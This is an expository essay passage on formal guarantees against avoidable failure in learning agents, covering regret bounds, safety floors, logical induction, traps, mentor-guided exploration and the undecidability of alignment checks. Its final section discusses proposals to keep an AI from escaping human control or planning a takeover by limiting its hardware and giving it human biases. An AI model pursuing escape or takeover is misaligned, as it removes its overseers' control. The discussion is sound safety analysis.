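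R_n = (total reward from always taking the best single option) − (total reward received)

The usual requirement is that R_n grow more slowly than n, so that a system cannot go on losing the same average amount per round for ever. If regret grows in proportion to the square root of n, for example, it might be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, and the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

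A system can meet a guarantee of low regret and still miss something obvious. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 on odd days and 0 on even days, while another does the reverse. A system that always takes the first has hardly any regret, because always taking the second would have given about the same total. Yet it gets only half the reward it would get by alternating. We can fix this case by adding "alternate" to the list of rival policies, but no list will cover every pattern that someone might notice.

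Low regret in the long run also allows a ruinous start. Wu and colleagues imagine a company whose website brings in a steady income. The manager wants to test other designs but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point. The researchers add the constraint that, after every round t,

reward received so far ≥ (1 − α) × reward the default would have paid so far

where α is 0.1 for this company. If the default pays 0.5 a round, it earns 50 in the first 100 rounds, so the system must earn at least 45. At most 10 of those rounds can go to trials that pay nothing. The trials also have to be spread out, because each round of the default adds 0.05 to what the system can afford to lose, and a worthless trial uses up 0.45. Nine rounds of the default therefore pay for one trial, and the first can come no earlier than round 10.

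The obvious method is to take the default until the savings cover the worst loss that learning could cause, then start learning. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of the order of 1/(0.1 × 0.5) = 20 in this example. Before each trial, their better method makes a cautious estimate of the savings that would remain if the trial went badly, and takes the default if the estimate is below zero. This adds a fixed-size penalty to the regret instead of multiplying it. They also prove that no method can avoid such a penalty in the worst case.

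The floor alone does not rule out stupidity either. A system that always takes the default satisfies it, even if another option would have yielded 0.9.

Sometimes trials are impossible, and designers have only records of what an existing policy did. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, show how to improve such a policy safely:

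1. Count how often each action appears in the records for each situation.
2. Where the count is below a chosen threshold, take the action exactly as often as the old policy did.
3. Elsewhere, choose whatever the records suggest is best.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward is at most ζ (zeta) below the old policy's. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less room for improvement.

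Proofs of this type can require enormous amounts of data. Laroche and colleagues quote an earlier formula for how many examples of every action in every situation would make it safe to trust the records completely. They tested their own method on a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. Suppose total rewards on such a grid lie between −1 and 1, each step's delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, and we want 95% confidence of losing no more than 0.1. The formula then requires about 8 million examples of each move from each square. Their method does not need that many for every move, because it can fall back on the old policy.

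They also tested a variant that could drop actions that looked bad even when the records contained few examples of them. This variant had no guarantee but was safer in their experiments than the method that had one. The lack of a proof is therefore not evidence that a system will behave badly. The method with the guarantee will also copy an old policy's mistakes whenever the records contain too few examples of anything better.

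### Holding out against limited reasoners

A trader can exploit an inconsistency only after finding it, and some inconsistencies are too hard to find. Standard probability theory makes no allowance for this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes the more realistic requirement that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited money from the reasoner's errors.

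"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 0.5 has to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains have none. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and makes another 50 cents every day from then on.

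A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can exploit it using computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as the square or cube. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion. Such a reasoner eventually learns any pattern that a fast program could profit from. For example, if a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner learns to expect one of these numbers for each new input, often long before it has time to run the program and check. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7.

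But a reasoner can satisfy the criterion and still have any finite number of disastrous days. Garrabrant and colleagues note that we could ruin all of the reasoner's beliefs on day 23, for instance by giving every statement a probability of zero, and it would still satisfy the criterion. That might not matter to a mathematician with unlimited time, but it would matter a great deal if the reasoner were running a power station.

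The method's inventors call it impractical, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of the computation needed for particular tasks. A stricter time limit on the traders would allow faster reasoners, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "dumber" because fewer traders test them.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies similar ideas to decisions. Suppose an agent can either take 0.6 for certain or receive the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and then choose, but the calculation is probably impossible in practice. If such digits are as unpredictable as coin tosses, it is sensible to take the 0.6.

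Their agent faces a long series of choices and estimates its reward before each one. It draws on a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Two conditions apply:

- the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run;
- if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent may go on rejecting it only if tests show that its promises are too high.

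To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues run an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has. Suppose one promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5, another promises 0.6 and delivers it, and both start with 4 units. The first loses 0.4 in each of eight rounds, then bids its last 0.8 in the ninth and gets back 0.5, which is too little to outbid the second. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually win another test.

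Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if every decision includes an easily identified option with a reward of at least L, the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. So nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that could decline and receive L.

The theory considers only the reward from the present decision. A farmer who always ate his seed corn could satisfy it, because eating the corn gives the largest immediate reward. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. The guarantee therefore covers only hypotheses that use a little less computing power than the agent, while the avoidable shortfall is measured against every program the agent's machine could run.

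### Recognising ignorance

None of the clauses so far requires a system to recognise when it does not know something. Laroche and colleagues compare their method to *knows what it knows* learning, a framework from 2008, because their method relies on the old policy whenever there is little evidence. A learner in this framework must answer each question or say "I don't know", after which it receives the right answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives must be accurate to within ε, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must stay below a stated limit.

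Suppose one of eight switches controls a lamp. Each day somebody sets the switches, and the learner is asked whether the lamp is on. It answers only if all the switches that might control the lamp are in the same position. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", observes the lamp and rules out at least one switch. It therefore outputs "I don't know" at most seven times and never gives a wrong answer.

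The limit matters because a system that always said "I don't know" would never be wrong either. The guarantee also requires the right explanation to be on the learner's list. If a motion sensor controls the lamp, the learner may rule out seven switches and then confidently predict the lamp's behaviour from the eighth. The image classifier GoogLeNet had a similar fault because it had no label for "none of these".

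Designers also have to score a system so that guessing is sometimes worse than saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can never lower the score. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. This works only if the system can estimate that probability accurately. The right penalty depends on U, because a wrong dose of medicine does more harm than a wrong answer in a quiz.

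### Correcting repeated errors

A guarantee can include Lieber and colleagues' idea of stupidity as persistence in error by limiting how often a system may repeat an error after being corrected. Suppose the learner with the lamp has to answer every day. If it goes with the majority of the remaining switches, each wrong answer rules out at least half of them. Starting with eight, it can make at most three mistakes.

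The correction has to arrive in time to be useful. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their reasoner's average error approaches zero if it learns whether each statement in a series is true before judging the next. They prove only that, without such feedback, the average error repeatedly returns close to zero, which allows long periods of bias in between.

An agent may also need more than feedback about the actions it chooses. A digger wasp that always inspects her burrow never learns what would have happened if she had pulled the cricket straight in. This is why the agent that Oesterheld and colleagues describe has to test the hypotheses it would otherwise reject.

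The system also needs enough memory to use the feedback. Eight bits are enough for the lamp, one for each switch the learner may have ruled out. Thornley's rule requires an agent to remember the options it turned down, and Oesterheld and colleagues' agent has to keep a record for each hypothesis. A language model that starts every conversation afresh cannot satisfy the clause across conversations unless someone retrains it or gives it notes from earlier ones. When we describe the machine M, we therefore have to specify what it can remember.

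It is difficult to decide what counts as the same error. A chess player could lose every game for a lifetime without making the same blunder twice, and so satisfy a clause against repeating errors. Treating every lost game as the same error would close this gap, but then even a good player could violate the clause by losing repeatedly to a stronger opponent.

### Combining the clauses

With these guarantees as clauses, a fuller specification for a stated U, M and E might read:

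1. **Shortfall.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the avoidable shortfall is at most ε.
2. **Floor.** After every round, the system has earned at least a share 1 − α of what a named default would have earned.
3. **Learning.** After n rounds, its regret compared with a stated list of policies is below a stated figure.
4. **Exploitation.** No opponent with stated computing power can take more than a stated amount from it.
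5. **Ignorance.** When it cannot act accurately enough, it asks for help or takes the default, and it does so no more than a stated number of times.
6. **Correction.** After a correction, it repeats an error no more than a stated number of times.

The theorems about the long run are not enough for the third and fourth clauses, which set limits for a particular date or amount. Those limits would need separate proofs.

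The guarantee does not need a separate clause requiring non-dominance. If another program did at least as well in every environment and better in one with nonzero probability, its average would be higher, so a program with no shortfall cannot be dominated. If we allow a shortfall of ε, a dominated program may satisfy the guarantee, but no other program can beat it by more than ε on average.

The first clause does not imply the second, because a good average can include a disaster. The second and third do not imply each other either. A learner that always takes the default stays above the floor but can have large regret, while one that experiments freely at the start may eventually have low regret but still fall below the floor along the way. The last two clauses are also independent. The learner that guesses about the lamp corrects itself quickly but gives wrong answers when it should admit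 ignorance. Another learner might admit ignorance at first but later, after a motion sensor replaced the switch, repeat the same wrong prediction every day.

Some of the clauses conflict. Suppose that a default pays 0.5 in each of 1,000 rounds, and that an untried option pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. One trial is enough to find out which. The earlier the trial, the more the system gains if the option turns out to be good, but a strict floor delays it:

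| Share of the default's total to keep | Earliest trial | Average total | Shortfall from the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Round 1 | 749.75 | 0 |
| 90% | Round 10 | 747.50 | 2.25 |
| 99% | Round 100 | 725.00 | 24.75 |
| 100% | Never | 500.00 | 249.75 |

A system loses very little here by keeping to a floor of 90%, but no system can keep to a floor of 99% and also have a shortfall below 20.

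Low regret can conflict with earning more. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer in which one option always pays 0.5, while the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. The second option therefore never pays an agent that takes it. The table gives the results over 100 rounds for three agents that do not choose at random:

| Rounds in which the agent takes the sure option | Reward received | Counted for always taking the sure option | Counted for always taking the other | Regret |
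|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The agent that earns the most has twice the regret of the one that earns half as much. Its regret comes from the 100 that the other option supposedly would have paid, but if the agent had taken that option every time, it would have received nothing. The agent can keep its regret low by choosing with random numbers that the environment cannot predict. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require such randomisation, and leave regret out of their criterion. We could keep the third clause for environments that do not predict the agent and drop it for opponents that may have a copy of the agent's code.

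Recognising ignorance can also conflict with keeping the total penalty low. The cautious learner with the lamp may ask up to seven questions, while the guessing learner may make up to three mistakes. If the penalty is 1 for a question and 10 for a mistake, the worst-case total is 7 for the cautious learner and 30 for the guessing one. If the penalty for a mistake is only 2, guessing is slightly better, with a worst case of 6 against 7.

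We can remove some of these conflicts by deciding which clauses take priority. If the floor comes first, we compare the system only with programs that also keep to the floor, so a system that waits until round 100 under a 99% floor has no shortfall. But with every clause we put first, some further loss no longer counts against the system. A designer who set a 100% floor could call a system that never tried the new option perfect, although one trial would have lost at most 0.5 and might have gained almost 500.

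## Limits on guarantees against avoidable failure

The untried option in that example was safe to test because the system could lose at most one round's reward and then go back to its default. Some mistakes, however, lead to a *trap*, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value. Where there are traps, even a very capable system cannot meet some of the guarantees.

### Two untested doors

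Suppose an agent faces two doors and has never opened either. One leads to a room that gives 1 unit of reward every round forever. The other ends the run, so the agent gets no further reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this kind of choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

An agent that opens the left door with probability p expects to lose a share 1 − p of the reward if the left door is the good one, and a share p if the right door is. At least one of these shares is a half or more, so in one of the two worlds its expected regret is at least 500 after 1,000 rounds and 5,000 after 10,000. No policy can therefore guarantee that the average regret per round will shrink. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most learning methods with proven performance assume either that no mistake is fatal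 or that numerous fatal mistakes during training are acceptable.

If either of two doors is equally likely to be the right one, opening the wrong one is not an avoidable failure, because no other program would have done better on average. An agent with no avoidable shortfall can therefore still lose everything.

Some researchers respond by comparing the agent's performance only with the best it could still achieve from its present position. They call the agent *asymptotically optimal* if the difference shrinks to zero over time. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has opened the wrong door meets this standard, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

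### Why trying everything is fatal

Guaranteeing asymptotic optimality in every computable environment is dangerous, even though the standard looks easy to meet because it ignores all past mistakes. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent with this guarantee ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

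The theorem depends on an assumption about the agent's actual environment, which they call "No Heaven". It means that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards for ever, although the agent may receive the maximum now and then. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent often passes a certain button, but presses it only 20 times and then never again.
2. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 21st press, and then pays the maximum reward for ever.
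3. In that environment, the agent would keep missing the maximum reward although one press would bring it. It would not be asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. The same goes for anything else it keeps having the chance to do.
5. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 presses and 0.004% after 1,000, and it goes on falling towards zero.

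Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" open. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. By their theorem, any event we choose either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer do anything that would lead to its own destruction. The term makes sense for an adult human, who would have no way of coming to harm only if she were confined so closely that she could do very little. For a chess program, the same condition would be more like safety than incapacity.

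One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An agent with the guarantee would have to keep trying for as long as it was able.

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, and it applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment. Designers can avoid this result by giving up the guarantee of good performance in worlds that nobody takes seriously, such as one in which the 21st press of a button brings endless bliss. These worlds resemble the "buddy environments" that Leike and Hutter used to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. However, the agent will do badly if one of the excluded worlds turns out to be real.

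### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. When Mentee acts for itself, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs. At other times it hands control to the mentor and learns from the mentor's actions and their results. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control.

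The probability that Mentee hands over to its mentor provably approaches zero, because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and can gain only a finite amount of information. Its performance also provably matches or exceeds the mentor's eventually.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The test was favourable to Mentee because few real mentors know where every trap is.

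Mentee explores more safely, but without a guarantee that its performance will approach the best possible. If the mentor never goes near a rich source of reward, Mentee may never find it. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and it may still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs. Like AIXI, the full version of Mentee is an ideal that no real computer could run.

Relying on a mentor can also require endless supervision. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. A low average error rate is not enough, because small risks add up. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting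 through 1,000 rounds without one.

Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. How often it asks and how much more risk it takes than the mentor both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. But the theorem allows learning to be extremely slow. The proof limits regret after T rounds to an amount that grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With 10 dimensions, halving the limit on average regret per round takes about 4 million times as many rounds. An agent might learn much faster in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

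### What no checker can decide

A system's makers could try to check its program in advance instead of waiting for trials to reveal its failures. But no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file that its user asked it to keep. If someone claimed to have such a checker, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would delete the file if the verdict was "safe" and stop without touching anything if the verdict was "unsafe", so the checker would be wrong either way.

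Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use a similar argument to introduce Rice's theorem (1953) in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. According to the theorem, if a property of what programs do holds for some programs but not others, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it holds. The theorem does not cover features of the code itself, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

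*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that evaluating any such property of a sufficiently general AI is undecidable. This is too strong if it means that nobody could verify a particular machine. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but we can still verify some individual programs. For example, we can easily prove that a one-line program that prints "hello" deletes no files.

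Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle we could follow a program through every state its machine can reach. Melo and colleagues answer that this would take a much bigger computer, a bigger one still to check that computer, and so on. Even one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states. This objection is about practicality, which is what matters for a guarantee limited to one machine. A program's shortfall on a finite machine, over a finite run in a simple environment, may be decidable in theory but infeasible to calculate.

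Checking is easier for some kinds of system than for others. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several results:

- For a common type of neural network (ReLU networks), verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.
- For one simplified type of transformer, the design behind most language models, it is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.
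- For general programs, it is undecidable.

These are worst cases, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They also suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless one. The filter guarantees acceptable outputs if its standard is right and the system always stops.

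A filter that checks outputs one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many of them. For example, it may let an agent empty a bank account through ten small payments, approving each one. A filter that replaced every output would meet its guarantee but be as useless as a learner that always answers "I don't know".

### Deciding how long to think

Checking takes time, like any other thinking. Suppose a chess program gains 8 points from its first second of thought about a move, 4 from the next and 2 from the third, but loses 3 points for each second it uses. Thinking for two seconds is best, for a net gain of 6. But if the program spends another second working this out, its net gain falls to 3, which is less than the 5 it would have gained by thinking about the move for one second and then playing.

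The program could first consider whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that would take time too. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could first choose a method for choosing the amount, and before that a method for choosing the method, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) finds the same regress in the rule that an agent should maximise a policy's utility minus a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate it.

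Researchers who study metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, can stop the regress after one step. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) reports that the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein considers an agent boundedly rational if it controls a given method of deliberation as well as possible. In the chess program, the method is the search and the control is the rule for when to stop searching. This standard is useful to someone who cannot change the search, but it cannot be used to judge whether another search would have been better.

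Bounded optimality, which ranks whole programs, avoids the regress because any time a program spends thinking about its own thinking already counts against its score. The best program may be one that always thinks for two seconds, although it never works out why two is right. Designers can also do some of the metareasoning in advance. Russell and Subramanian mention a method by Russell and Eric Wefald that lets a program quickly estimate whether another calculation is worth the time.

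The designers still have to find a good program, and their search also takes time and effort. The regress is therefore a reason not to demand that anyone prove they have found the best program in the best possible way, but it does not show that a best program is impossible. Some theorists have instead treated the endless series of decisions as a single problem and tried to prove that it has a solution. Thorstad objects that this seems very different from the situation of people with limited time and attention.

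A guarantee against all foolish answers could rule out the best policy, since even that policy may include some. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10. People could avoid such errors by always calculating slowly instead of giving their quick answer, but they would waste a great deal of effort on questions for which the quick answer was right.

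### The price of caution

A system can also lose by being too careful. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a simplified version of AIXI, an agent that always maximises its expected reward. The agent chooses between two actions in each round. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives no reward until some unknown round and a reward of 1 in every later round, but there is a 50% chance that this change never happens. The agent values each round's reward 10% less than the previous round's.

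At the start, there is a 25% chance that the risky action already yields a reward of 1. Trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never yield 1 is now 102/103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps to the safe action from then on. If the risky action starts to yield 1 in round 150, the agent will miss half of the available reward forever.

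Cohen and colleagues think it can be reasonable to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that never stop. The agent made no avoidable mistake, judged by its own beliefs. But someone who knew about the change in round 150 might call it stupid for never trying again, just as critics of the digger wasp call her stupid for repeating her inspection.

Lieber and colleagues argue that we should not be afraid of error, because anything that learns more than a list of memorised cases risks being wrong. They mention Charles Goodyear, who discovered how to vulcanise rubber through a blunder but needed intelligence to recognise its use. They want people and machines to accept the risk of error but control it by having ways to question their own conclusions.

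PredPol, a program the Los Angeles Police Department used to decide which areas to patrol, illustrates the danger of collecting data only where a program's predictions point. Officers recorded more crimes in the areas where the program sent them because they were not in other areas to observe any. These records led the program to predict still more crime in the same areas. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen areas would have looked wasteful, but it would have produced evidence that could correct the predictions.

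The advice to accept error applies only to recoverable errors. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to bringing up children. Parents try to make the world safe enough to explore, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. Designers who know where the traps are can protect a machine from them and let it experiment freely elsewhere. Designers who don't know have to supervise it more closely or accept that it will learn less.

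### Whether to want the property at all

Some researchers think a machine that avoids stupidity too well could be dangerous. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) worry that an AI with general abilities could become far more intelligent than people and escape their control. To prevent this, they propose limiting it to roughly human ability or less.

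Some of their limits are on hardware. They would allow at most 10 gigabytes of storage, for example, because a machine with more could carry a copy of Wikipedia and have permanent access to a vast amount of human knowledge. They would also slow down its processing and prevent it from rewriting its own code. Other limits involve giving the machine human biases. The planning fallacy, a tendency to be too optimistic about plans, would keep it from successfully planning a takeover, and a status quo bias would make it prefer to leave things as they are.

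The hardware limits are compatible with a guarantee against avoidable failure, because a small machine that runs the best program it can has no avoidable shortfall. The biases do create a shortfall if we judge the machine only by how well it does its tasks. But if the goal also includes staying under human control, the best program may do its tasks a little worse. So it makes sense to decide on the goal before asking for the guarantee, since a machine that pursues a bad goal without avoidable failures may be worse than one that often fails.

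Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit several weaknesses in their proposal. A machine with slow hardware could still think much better than people, though more slowly. It may be impossible to build a generally intelligent machine under such heavy restrictions. The method also cannot make a superintelligent machine safe.

A further objection is that weak systems can also do harm. Lieber and colleagues describe the case of Dong Mingzhu, a Chinese businesswoman whose portrait appeared in her company's bus advertisements. Traffic cameras recognised her face as the buses passed, and an automatic system recorded her each time as a pedestrian crossing the road illegally. She quickly lost points in a social credit system that can deny people services such as public transport. The system was good at recognising faces but could not tell a person from a picture on a bus. A better understanding of context would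 have helped her, whereas making the system less capable would not. Plaut and colleagues also count medical errors and crashes by robotic vehicles as catastrophes, and these do not require superhuman intelligence either.

The biases could also cause new failures. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that confirmation bias would strengthen a machine's belief that it should help people, but the bias would strengthen a mistaken belief just as well, and the machine would persist in its error. A machine with the planning fallacy might attempt a takeover that a better planner would recognise as hopeless, and people could get hurt before the attempt failed. A surgical robot with the same bias might begin an operation it could not finish.
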